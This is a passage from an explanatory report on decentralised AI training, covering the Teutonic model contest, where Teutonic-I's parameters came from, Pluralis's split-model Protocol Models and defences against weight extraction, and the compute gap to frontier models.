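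The best model so far is the "king", and anyone can challenge it:

1. **Download.** A miner downloads the king's parameters.
2. **Train.** The miner trains the model privately, with any data, method and hardware, for any length of time. Only the architecture has to stay the same.
3. **Submit.** The miner uploads the complete new model.
4. **Choose the test.** Software picks passages of 2,048 tokens from a large pool of text. The choice depends on a code from the blockchain entry that records the submission, which makes it hard for the miner to prepare for those particular passages.
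5. **Duel.** The king and the challenger both predict the same passages.
6. **Replace.** If the challenger is reliably better, it becomes the new king, and the next miners start from it.

In the April version, the miner behind the reigning king received all the subnet's rewards.

#### The test for a new king

For each passage *i*, the software calculates how much better the challenger predicted it:

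dᵢ = (king's loss on passage i) − (challenger's loss on passage i)

Some passages are much harder to predict than others, but this affects both models, so subtracting one model's loss from the other's removes most of the effect.

A positive average could still be luck, so the software uses a method called the bootstrap. It randomly draws a new set of differences from the original ones, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times. The model's information page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, gives a default significance level of 0.001, so the lower bound is roughly the tenth-lowest of the 10,000 averages. The challenger wins only if this bound is above 0.0015.

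Suppose a duel uses 10,000 passages, as in April, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05. The uncertainty in their average is 0.05 / √10,000 = 0.0005, and the lower bound is about 3.1 times that below the average. A challenger that is better by 0.004 has a lower bound of about 0.0025 and wins, while one that is better by 0.003 has a lower bound just under 0.0015 and narrowly fails.

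This is a strict test. Even if every challenger's true advantage had been exactly 0.0015, only about two of the contest's 2,163 duels would have produced a winner by luck. The test also handles copying more simply than Gauntlet does, because a copy of the king has an advantage of zero.

Like Gauntlet, the duel can miss harmful behaviour that doesn't raise the average loss. The risk is greater for Teutonic-I because the winner replaces the whole model, whereas Covenant-72B's software averaged each peer's update with the others.

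### What the contest saves and what it wastes

Miners never exchange gradients or pseudo-gradients, so a slow connection hardly matters. Teutonic-I takes up about 17 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. For each attempt, a miner with a 60 Mbps home connection needs about 38 minutes to download the king and another 38 to upload a challenger. By contrast, a Covenant-72B peer had to download about 38 gigabytes every round, roughly every 20 minutes.

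The drawback is that miners do not pool their computing power. Every peer in a DiLoCo run contributes to the next version of the model, but when ten miners challenge the same king, at most one of their models replaces it, and the training behind the others does not improve the king. dendriteholdings reports 203 winners in 2,163 duels, so about 91% of the submissions failed. The losing miners may still have learned something about what works.

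Frequent changes of king also discourage long training runs. A new king took over about every eight hours on average, so a miner who trained for two days would typically have had to beat a model five or six kings newer than the one they started from.

Each miner also needs enough memory to train the whole model. At 10 to 16 bytes per parameter, Teutonic-I needs 86 to 138 gigabytes, which is too much for a gaming card but fits on one or two data-centre chips. A miner could use less memory by adjusting only some of the parameters. Training all of a trillion-parameter model would take 10 terabytes even at 10 bytes per parameter, or more than 100 chips with 96 gigabytes each. The contest removes the need for fast connections between participants, but each serious participant would need their own cluster to train a very large model.

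### How good Teutonic-I is

The contest for Teutonic-I ran for 70 days, from 2 June to 10 August 2026. dendriteholdings markets the model as "10B", although it has 8.6 billion parameters, and reports these scores:

| Benchmark | Teutonic-I | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.3 | 67.1 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 63.8 | 56.8 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.4 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 49.0 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
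| WinoGrande | 77.4 | 75.9 | 63.3 |
| GPQA | 34.0 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 39.4 | 20.8 | 1.0 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 62.3 | 57.6 | 45.4 |

Teutonic-I has less than an eighth as many parameters as Covenant-72B but scored higher on 10 of the 11 tests. These would be excellent results for a small model that volunteers had trained from scratch.

However, nobody has independently reproduced these results, and dendriteholdings concedes that outsiders cannot reconstruct the comparison exactly because the test settings are missing. The published files also lack the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, so users have to identify the right one before they can run the model properly.

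The model may also have memorised the answers to some benchmark questions during training. The organisers drew the test passages from 12 datasets totalling more than four trillion tokens, but have not named the datasets or reported checking them for benchmark questions. The miners chose their own training data, which could also have included benchmark questions.

It is also unclear why the organisers released the 191st king, from 1 August, as the best one. Twelve later models won the title, each by beating the king before it, and the organisers do not explain how they compared the kings. They changed the mixture of test text during the contest, so a later king may have been better on the new mixture but worse overall.

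### Where the starting parameters came from

The organisers call Teutonic-I a "pretrained" model and describe the contest as decentralised pre-training, but they do not say what the first king was. The main possibilities are random parameters, an earlier model called Quasar, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

Teutonic-I is unlikely to have started from random parameters. Only one miner's training survives each change of king, so the final model comes from a chain of single-miner runs. On average, a Covenant-72B peer trained at about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A chain of miners with similar machines, training nonstop for 70 days, would reach about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than half of what INTELLECT-1 used to reach much lower scores. Some miners may have had larger clusters and much better data, but going from random parameters to 75.3 on MMLU in this way would still be remarkable.

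The architecture's name, Quasar, suggests the second possibility. SILX AI's *Quasar 10B* describes an earlier pre-trained model, and dendriteholdings' comparison lists a "Quasar 10B" with an MMLU score of 49.6. If the contest started from that model, the miners improved it greatly, but nothing published about the contest shows that it did.

The evidence for Qwen3.5-9B is stronger. Teutonic-I has the same main dimensions that Qwen lists for that model: 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and a repeating pattern of three linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer. The numbers of attention heads and the feed-forward size also match those listed by ApX, a site that catalogues models. A contest upload, Hippius' *teutonic hotkey14*, labels its architecture as Quasar but includes code files named after Qwen3.5. So does *base*, a model that the miner scoutminer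 published on Hugging Face.

These matches show that Teutonic-I almost certainly uses Qwen's design. They do not prove that it uses Qwen's trained parameters, because anyone can take an open design and start from random parameters. A further hint is that CortexLM places its *Teutonic 1 Chat Preview*, a later chat model of about the same size, in the Qwen3.5 "architecture lineage" and asks users to respect the terms of the Qwen base model.

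Even if the first king had random parameters, the published rules would not have stopped a miner from converting Qwen's parameters to the contest's format and submitting them as a challenger. The duel tests how well a model predicts text and doesn't check who trained it. unarbos's *Distil* describes another winner-takes-all contest, run by the same developer account that hosts Teutonic's code, in which miners openly compress an existing Qwen model into a smaller one.

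Comparing the parameters directly could settle the question, and a recent case shows that this can work even when someone has altered them. In August 2026, SILX AI released another Quasar model, which it presented as the product of a long training run. Anonymous auditors reported in *Quasar-230k* that the model consisted mostly of parameters from Ling-mini, an existing open model, reordered and with some signs reversed. After undoing these changes, they found that about 95% of the values in its main layers were identical to Ling-mini's. SILX AI acknowledges in its own *Quasar-230K* that it started from Ling-mini. Somebody could examine Teutonic-I's parameters in the same way, though the Quasar case is not evidence about them.

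If the miners started from Qwen3.5-9B, it is fair to compare Teutonic-I with that model, as INTELLECT-2 was compared with QwQ-32B, and the lead over Covenant-72B may be mostly Alibaba's work. Until dendriteholdings reports Qwen's scores, or someone traces where the parameters came from, Teutonic-I is weak evidence that strangers can train a good model from scratch.

### The trillion-parameter plan

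Teutonic-I is also far smaller than the model Steeves had promised. In April, TAO Daily quoted him as saying that Teutonic would train a 1-billion-parameter model in a week, a 30-billion-parameter model in a month, and eventually a trillion-parameter model. BlockEden.xyz reported that the trillion-parameter run would take place in mid-to-late May.

The contest began with a small model of 0.9 billion parameters that used the design of Google's Gemma 3. Its loss started at about 13, roughly that of a model with random parameters choosing among some 260,000 tokens, so the first contest probably started from scratch. A later post, TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*, described plans for a 24-billion-parameter model. The June contest then produced an 8.6-billion-parameter model, less than 1% of a trillion, and no trillion-parameter run appears to have taken place.

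The announced successor is larger, but it was still untrained when its files appeared in August. According to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, it is a mixture-of-experts model with about 110 billion parameters, all of them randomly initialized, and about 7.3 billion are active for each token. Starting from random numbers makes its origin much clearer than Teutonic-I's. Its modified design should also make it harder for a miner to substitute a model trained elsewhere.

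Each token will take slightly less computation than for Teutonic-I, because fewer parameters are active. But a miner will need at least 1.1 terabytes of memory to train the whole model, which means about 12 chips with 96 gigabytes each. If each winner trained at the speed of an average Covenant-72B peer, the chain of winners would need about 19 weeks to train on 1.1 trillion tokens, the amount used for Covenant-72B.

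Teutonic does not appear to have published results for this model by early October 2026. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release about Bittensor's September conference, highlights another team's 8-billion-parameter training run but does not mention Teutonic-II.

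## Pluralis and models split across consumer machines

DiLoCo, DeMo, SparseLoCo and Teutonic's contest all require each participant to have a machine that can hold the whole model. Pluralis Research wants people to train large models on ordinary graphics cards, so it gives each machine only a few of the model's layers. Alexander Long founded the company, according to Weiss (2025), *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*.

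### Why an ordinary computer can't hold the whole model

With AdamW and the standard 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 8 billion parameters takes:

- 16 GB for the parameters, at 2 bytes each
- 16 GB for the gradient, at 2 bytes per parameter
- 32 GB for a more precise copy of the parameters, at 4 bytes each
- 64 GB for AdamW's two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares, at 4 bytes each

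The total is 128 GB, not counting working space. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which sets out Pluralis's original plan, concludes that individuals can take part only if the software splits the model between machines.

### How a split model trains

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer passes its results, the *activations*, to the next. The activations are a row of numbers for each token, and the length of the row is the model's *width*. Pluralis puts consecutive layers on different machines, a form of model parallelism called pipeline parallelism.

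Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how this worked for Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters and seven groups of layers, or stages:

1. **Forward.** A coordinating program, the trainer, sends a passage of up to 4,096 tokens to a machine in the first stage. The machine runs its layers and returns the activations, which the trainer forwards to a machine in the next stage.
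2. **Loss.** The last stage predicts the tokens and computes the loss.
3. **Backward.** The trainer sends gradients back through the same machines in reverse order. Each machine works out the gradient for its own parameters, keeps it, and returns the gradient that the previous stage needs.
4. **Update.** When the machines in a stage have processed 2,048 passages between them, each one updates its own parameters.

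A middle stage had about 0.9 billion parameters, judging by the size of the updates its machines exchanged. At 16 bytes per parameter, that comes to about 14 GB of memory. The software moved the AdamW optimizer's records to the computer's main memory, which freed memory on the graphics card.

The difficulty is sending data between stages. At Pluralis-8B's width of 5,120, the activations for one passage total 671 megabits. Sending them at 200 Mbps takes 3.4 seconds, but a typical middle-stage machine needed only about 0.3 seconds to process a passage in one direction.

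#### Why wider models need less bandwidth

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, found configurations in which larger models are less demanding on the network. The reason is that a layer of width *d* sends *d* numbers per token but has about 12*d*² parameters, so its forward pass takes about 24*d*² operations per token. These are the figures for the widths of two models that Pluralis has trained:

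| Width | Numbers sent per token | Operations per token in one layer | Operations per number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 101 million | 49,000 |
| 5,120 | 5,120 | 629 million | 123,000 |

The wider model sends 2.5 times as much data between machines but does 6.25 times as much computation. A chip of the same speed can therefore run without waiting for data on 40% of the bandwidth.

Ryabinin and colleagues used this to train a model on Nvidia T4 chips with connections below 200 Mbps. The model had 1 billion parameters, but would have had about 13 billion if its layers hadn't shared them. Width alone isn't enough for Pluralis-8B, whose activations would still take about 12 times as long to send as to compute.

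### Protocol Models: sending 51 numbers instead of 5,120

Compression is harder here than in data parallelism because every layer builds on the one before, so small errors accumulate. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoids these errors with a method that Pluralis also calls Protocol Models.

Each layer adds its result to a running total for the token. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict these additions to a *subspace*, a small set of directions that all the layers share. A machine then only has to send how far the total has moved in each of these directions.

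Suppose the width is 3 and the only allowed direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A token starts at (5, 1, 2), and the layers move it 10 units in that direction, which adds (6, 8, 0). The running total is now (11, 9, 2), but the machine sends only the number 10. The next machine already has the starting point and the direction, so it can rebuild the total exactly.

For a real model, with *k* directions stored as the columns of a matrix U, the calculation is:

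- Sender: c = (X − X₀)U
- Receiver: X = cUᵀ + X₀

X is the running total and X₀ is its starting value, which depends only on the token and its position. The gradients can be compressed in the same way, because the earlier layers can change the total only in the allowed directions, so the rest of the gradient would not affect those layers.

Pluralis-8B used about 51 directions, a 100-fold reduction. The 671 megabits shrink to 6.7, which take about 0.03 seconds at 200 Mbps.

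Ramasinghe and colleagues call the method lossless, which is true of the transmission, but the model itself is more restricted than an ordinary one. They argue that the restriction does little harm because the relevant parts of an unrestricted 2-billion-parameter model drifted towards a small subspace during training anyway. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model with its layers split across four regions of the world, and report that it learned as well over the internet as with data-centre connections. In other tests, 80 Mbps connections were enough for billion-parameter models on low-end chips.

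### What happens when a machine drops out

Pluralis-8B had about 16 machines per middle stage, each with its own copy of that stage. With only one machine per stage, the run would stop if any machine left. The trainer keeps the activations it has passed along, so the machines don't need to store anything about a passage of text between the forward and backward passes. When a machine stops responding, the trainer switches to another one with a copy of the same stage.

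Each machine updates its own parameters, so the copies slowly drift apart. To limit this drift, the machines in a stage average 5% of their parameters in the background every 20 steps, choosing a different 5% each time, so it takes 400 steps to cover them all. A machine that misses a round keeps its old values for a while, and one that fails two rounds out of three shuts itself down.

This drift is also why gradients return through the same machines that ran the forward pass. When Avraham and colleagues let any copy handle the backward pass of a 1-billion-parameter model, the model's loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

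A new machine downloads a saved, usually outdated copy of its stage. For the first 400 steps it only receives averages, and for the next 100 it processes passages without influencing the other copies. At about 50 seconds per step, the machine takes about seven hours to become a full participant.

The system coped well with constant turnover. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures over the run. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps. In tests on the smaller model, however, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging.

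### What the public runs achieved

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public runs:

| | Node0-7.5B | Pluralis-8B | Pluralis-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | May–June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Training tokens | 36.6 billion | 500 billion | 62.4 billion |
| Total FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens) | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²² | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

The list gives 531.8 billion tokens for Pluralis-8B, but Avraham and colleagues report 500 billion, which fits the number of steps and the batch size. Even this run used less than half as much computation as INTELLECT-1.

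**Node0-7.5B** came closest to training a model on a crowd of home computers. Pluralis says the run used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world, and according to a copy of the project's instructions, *node0*, a card with 16 GB of memory was enough. But the model was trained on only about five tokens per parameter, compared with 100 for INTELLECT-1, so the run tested the system and could not have produced a strong model.

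**Pluralis-13B** was also a systems test, in which machines passed activations directly to each other instead of through trainers. In a separate Pluralis experiment, *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Macs that weren't cabled together generated rollouts while a data-centre GPU updated the model.

#### Who supplied the computing power for Pluralis-8B

In an opinion article, an investor wrote that the June 2026 run used thousands of mixed GPUs. Avraham and colleagues report much lower numbers: 330 contributor machines over 40 days, with a limit of about 60 at a time, and 44 machines that Pluralis operated itself. The investor may have confused the run with Node0.

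The GPUs were mixed, and many were not consumer hardware. Gaming cards made up 55% of the contributors' machines over the whole run and about 40% by late June. The rest were professional workstation cards and the L40S, a data-centre card. Contributors needed 80 GB of main memory and a 200 Mbps download speed. Half of their machines had more than 500 GB of memory, which suggests that many were servers rather than home computers. Pluralis says its runs include rented cloud machines.

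Contributors probably supplied less than half of the computing power. On 19 May, just before most of them joined, the Pluralis dashboard showed their share as 8%. Later, Pluralis's own machines in the first and last stages alone provided 30% of the pool's theoretical speed. If its machines in the middle stages used the same graphics cards as those, Pluralis's total share was about 56%.

#### How fast and how good it was

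The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. For each unit of theoretical chip speed, it was 63% as productive as a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips training a similar model. Its roughly 100 machines did the work of about 26 H100s, or a little over three of the servers that INTELLECT-1's contributors used.

Machines with longer network delays processed fewer passages, although they also tended to have slower GPUs. Slow downloads were not the main problem once machines met the entry requirement. GPUs in the middle stages were busy less than half the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare capacity there in case contributors left.

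Avraham and colleagues judge quality by training loss, not benchmarks, which makes Pluralis-8B hard to compare with the other projects' models. Pluralis-8B's final loss was 2.41. A centralised run on the same data, which lasted less than half as long, had a slightly lower loss at the same stage of training. That run used the same compression and averaging, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines but not any harm from those methods.

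Pluralis also stopped training early, at 60,000 steps. It had planned the learning rate schedule for about 155,000 steps, enough to cover the whole 1.3-trillion-token dataset. When training stopped, the learning rate was still more than 60% of its peak, and lowering it further would probably have improved the model.

#### Could the method train much larger models?

A larger model needs more stages or larger ones. At 0.9 billion parameters per machine, a model the size of Covenant-72B would need about 80 stages, each with several copies. Every extra stage adds network delay and makes coordination harder. Avraham and colleagues expect the balance between computing and communication to improve with size, but in the run they describe, they tested this only up to 8.6 billion parameters.

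### Does anyone hold the full model?

Avraham and colleagues say that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This claim is important to Pluralis's business plan because, if nobody can take a full copy of the model, the network can charge for using it and share the income among the people who trained it.

For Pluralis-8B, the claim holds for individual machines but not for Pluralis itself. The company ran machines in all seven stages at the same time, which together held the whole model. Its machines also saved copies of the stages to cloud storage. Pluralis could therefore have assembled the complete model at any time. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised and depended on the company's machines.

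Outside contributors had less access because the system assigned them only to the five middle stages, which contain 20 of the 32 layers. Splitting a model makes theft harder, but someone could still leave and rejoin until they had collected all five stages, and then train replacements for the missing parts.

#### Making stolen pieces incompatible

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against someone collecting a model's pieces over time. At regular intervals, neighbouring stages change their parameters in opposite ways, so the changes cancel out and the whole model behaves as before.

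Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies by 3, for a total of 6. The first stage then multiplies its number by a random factor, say 5, and the second divides its number by the same factor, giving 10 and 0.6. After two more changes, with factors of 4 and 2, the stages have 80 and 0.075. The total is still 6 after every change. But an attacker who copied the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the third gets 10 × 0.075 = 0.75 instead of 6. A real model uses random rotations of the activations instead of random factors.

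In simulations, 10,000 such changes barely affected the predictions of two small models, and the method slowed training by 1.6%. Long and colleagues also tried to repair a stolen 1-billion-parameter model whose pieces didn't match by training it further. This took at least 60% of the computation needed to train it from scratch.

The protection depends on attackers controlling very few machines. In a network with 20 stages and 50 copies of each, Long and colleagues' formula gives an attacker with 0.1% of the machines less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success over a million changes. An attacker with 1% would almost certainly succeed if the network kept moving machines between stages at random, so Long and colleagues recommend keeping each machine in the same stage.

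They tested the method only in simulations on single machines, with models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Pluralis-8B does not appear to have used it. The run's published settings don't mention it, and its optimizer, AdamW, lacks a property that the method needs. Pluralis has therefore not yet shown that a public run can produce a model that nobody can extract. Long and colleagues warn that if it succeeds, outsiders would also be unable to inspect the parameters for safety problems or disable them.

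## How far behind the frontier these models are

Covenant-72B is the largest model that peers are known to have trained from scratch over the internet. Training it took about a thousandth of the computation used for a frontier model from the previous year, and it performs about as well as a model that Meta released in 2023. The size of the gap depends on whether one compares computing power, test scores or release dates. The gap is much smaller for models that a small team builds on a large company's open weights (parameters that anyone can download).

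### Computing power

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Grok 4 represents the frontier here because there appears to be no public estimate for the strongest closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table also includes DeepSeek-R1, a strong open-weight model trained in a data centre. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

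| Model | Date | Total FLOP | How much more Grok 4 took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times |
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 6.0 × 10²² | 8,300 times |
| Consilience (unfinished) | August 2025 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 125 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

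Epoch AI's often-repeated statement that internet-trained models use 1,000 times less compute than frontier models is about right for Covenant-72B, but the gap is larger for the others.

Frontier training compute has probably grown since Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it grows about fivefold a year. If that continued, a frontier model from September 2026 would have taken around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, nearly 7,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Nobody outside the AI companies can check this projection.

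Comparing speeds also gives a larger gap. Epoch AI puts the theoretical training speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, more than 4,000 times the 7 × 10¹⁶ at which Covenant AI's network trained Covenant-72B. Training Covenant-72B would have taken less than half an hour at Fairwater's speed, while training Grok 4 would take more than 200 years at the network's speed. Epoch AI puts the difference in speed at only about 300 times, because it uses its own higher figure of 9 × 10¹⁷ for the network.

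Total FLOP measures how much computation the chips did, and developers differ in how much ability they get from it. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 is probably inefficient for its size, so the table may overstate the gap in ability. But training over the internet usually improves a model a little less per operation than training in a data centre, which may lead the table to understate the gap.

### Test scores

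Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates from Prime Intellect's reported results that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167.

The points have no natural unit, but other models' scores show the scale. Epoch AI scores GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126 and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at about 142. INTELLECT-1 was therefore about 44 points behind the frontier around the time of its release. The other 25 points of its gap to GPT-6 Astra come from frontier models improving over the next 22 months, when Prime Intellect was no longer working on INTELLECT-1.

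The 69-point gap probably overstates how far the best internet-trained model now trails the frontier, because Covenant-72B scored twice as high as INTELLECT-1 on MMLU. An ECI score for Covenant-72B would allow a more useful comparison, but nobody appears to have published one.

Epoch AI also uses the estimate to judge how much distributed training reduces a model's quality. INTELLECT-1's score of 98 puts it level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Alibaba programming model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute. Epoch AI concludes that the loss of quality looks modest. However, this single comparison is weak evidence, because Alibaba's model has about a seventh as many parameters and specialises in code.

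### Release dates

Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B in Lidin and colleagues' tests. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in July 2023 and Covenant AI published its report in March 2026, so the lag is 32 months.

The lag behind the frontier is longer, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, four months before LLaMA-2-70B came out. Covenant-72B was therefore more than three years behind the best closed models. The seven tests used in the comparison are also mostly multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense, and don't cover the long tasks with many actions that newer models can do.

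The lag is even longer when measured by compute. If frontier training compute grew five-fold a year, it passed Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2021, about 4.3 years before Grok 4 and five years before Covenant-72B. The team made up part of the difference with methods and data that did not exist in 2021, which is also how it roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the compute. Small teams benefit from published research this way whether or not they train over the internet.

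### Starting from a large company's model

INTELLECT-3 and Hermes 4.3 are much closer to the frontier than Covenant-72B, but Z.ai and ByteDance did most of the work behind them by training the base models. INTELLECT-3's post-training did not take place over the internet either.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A small team that post-trains such a model starts roughly that far behind and falls further behind during training, which took two months for INTELLECT-3. Its model may end up half a year behind the frontier, compared with more than three years for a model trained from scratch.

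Post-training can also take very little compute. Developers often train a weaker model on answers from a stronger one, which is usually called distillation. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which Covenant AI's network could do in about three hours. DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size, built on an Alibaba base model, scored 72.6% on AIME, a maths competition, compared with 79.8% for R1.

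However, distillation depends on having a good base model of reasonable size. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general, and that frontier companies could restrict access to their strongest models. It guesses that distillation shrinks a ten-fold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. A team with a thousandth of the frontier's compute would then still be behind by a hundred-fold or more if it had to train the base model itself.

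Small teams therefore depend on large companies continuing to release their weights, and those companies change their minds. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI describes Alibaba as leaning towards closed releases. Baidu, another Chinese company, switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek released R1. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but by April 2026 the company reportedly meant to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Meta has since released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, as Hindustan Times reported in August 2026.

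If these releases stopped, small teams could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind as the frontier advanced. Covenant-72B better indicates what they could then build by themselves.

### The penalty for adding peers

A scattered team needs far more peers to catch up, but DiLoCo becomes less efficient as peers are added. Charles and colleagues measured this using the same total number of tokens in every run, so each peer trained on less text when there were more of them.

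Their results give the extra loss, which is hard to interpret on its own. Their formula for ordinary data parallelism converts it into compute:

- With *N* parameters, the loss is about 18.1 × N^(−0.0953).
- They used 20 training tokens per parameter, so total FLOP grows with N².
- Lowering the loss by 1% therefore takes about 23% more FLOP.

The last column of this table applies that conversion:

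| Model size | Peers | Extra loss compared with data parallelism | Extra FLOP needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 8 | 3.9% | 2.2 times |
| 180 million | 8 | 2.3% | 1.6 times |
| 2.4 billion | 8 | 1.1% | 1.25 times |
| 2.4 billion | 4 | 0.3% | 1.06 times |
| 10 billion | 4 | 0.3% | 1.06 times |

The penalty falls quickly as small models get larger, but it hardly changed between 2.4 and 10 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the largest models instead of searching for the best ones, which may have hidden a further drop.

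#### From eight peers to 10,000

Epoch AI does not show how it gets from a penalty of 1.5 at eight peers to one of six at 10,000, but the numbers fit a rule in which every eightfold increase in peers multiplies the penalty by 1.5. Going from one peer to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6.

Charles and colleagues also fitted a formula that includes the number of peers, M:

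loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

To keep the loss constant as the number of peers, M, rises, total FLOP has to grow by a factor of M^0.236, which is 1.6 at eight peers and almost nine at 10,000. Of the four kinds of formula the paper compares, this one was the worst at predicting held-out results, and the paper leaves the right form as an open problem. The difference between six and nine is therefore small compared with the uncertainty in either.

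The average Covenant-72B peer trained at about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a network would need about 14,000 such peers to match Grok 4's total training compute in 100 days. With a six-fold penalty, it would need 600 days or many more peers. SparseLoCo would also need changes, because every peer downloads every other peer's update. Even for a model of Covenant-72B's size, each peer would have to download about 14,000 updates of 2 gigabytes, or 28 terabytes, per round unless other servers combined the updates first.

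#### Newer tests with more peers

In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 peers. DiLoCo's loss was up to 16.5% higher than with data parallelism. By the conversion above, closing that gap would take about 25 times as much compute, whereas Epoch AI's rule gives only 2.6 times for 128 peers.

Horoi and colleagues' own method, IsoLoCo, reduced the extra loss to 9.7%, equivalent to a roughly sevenfold compute gap. It averages the pseudo-gradients, then splits each matrix of the average into separate directions and makes them equally strong so that a few don't dominate the rest.

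These results probably exaggerate the problem for a real run. The model was tiny, and the conversion comes from experiments on different data. Horoi and colleagues also kept the total batch at about 524,000 tokens, so with 128 workers, each processed only about 4,100 tokens per step, compared with 393,000 for a Covenant-72B peer. But a frontier-scale run couldn't entirely avoid small batches per peer. If 10,000 peers shared DeepSeek-V3's maximum batch of 63 million tokens, each would get about 6,300.

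*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the loss. Optimizers such as AdamW rescale each gradient before using it, and rescaling before averaging gives a different result from rescaling afterwards. An extreme example is an optimizer that keeps only the sign of each number. If two peers have gradients of 3 and −1 for the same parameter, the average is 1, which is positive, so the optimizer moves the parameter. If each peer takes the sign first, they get 1 and −1, which average to 0, and the parameter does not move.

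Random noise causes another part of the loss. Each peer's update contains some noise from the text that peer trained on, and averaging leaves the most noise in the directions where the individual updates were noisiest. Belilovsky and colleagues found that optimizers that spread the noise evenly across all directions degraded less with many peers. In runs with 8 to 96 replicas, the best of these optimizers reduced the degradation at 96 replicas by up to 6% compared with existing methods. Every method still got worse as replicas were added, but the gap to data parallelism narrowed as models and datasets grew.

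Evidence also conflicts on how often large models need to exchange updates. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate long gaps between exchanges better. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite, with 1,000 inner steps between exchanges doing little harm to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeable harm at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model was trained on a different dataset, which could account for the difference. Charles and colleagues tested gaps of up to 300 steps, so both findings could also be right for the gaps they tested.

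A six-fold penalty at 10,000 peers is thus a reasonable but untested guess. Larger models and better optimizers could reduce the penalty, but the results with 128 workers suggest it could be much higher.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI predicted that training over the internet could work at frontier scale, but that developers were unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade.

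#### What the known methods allow

Epoch AI's technical argument starts from INTELLECT-1, which sent 8-bit numbers. Sending 4-bit numbers would halve the traffic, and sending only a quarter of those numbers would reduce it to an eighth of the original, so the same connections could handle a model eight times larger. Developers usually train larger models on proportionally more text, so the total compute would be 64 times larger. Sending data while computation continues could double the feasible model size again and quadruple the compute. Together these steps would bring a training run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a thirtieth of Grok 4's total.

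Covenant-72B confirms the point about model size. It has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, and its peers spent less of their time communicating. But its training used only eight times as much compute, because it trained on about the same amount of text. Compute was limited by the number of chips that joined and the time they had.

#### The catch-up calculation

Epoch AI found that the largest internet-trained runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew five-fold a year. If both rates continue, the gap will shrink four-fold each year, and a 1,000-fold gap will close in about five years (4⁵ ≈ 1,000). Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold, close to Consilience's gap. Either way, internet-trained models would catch up around 2031.

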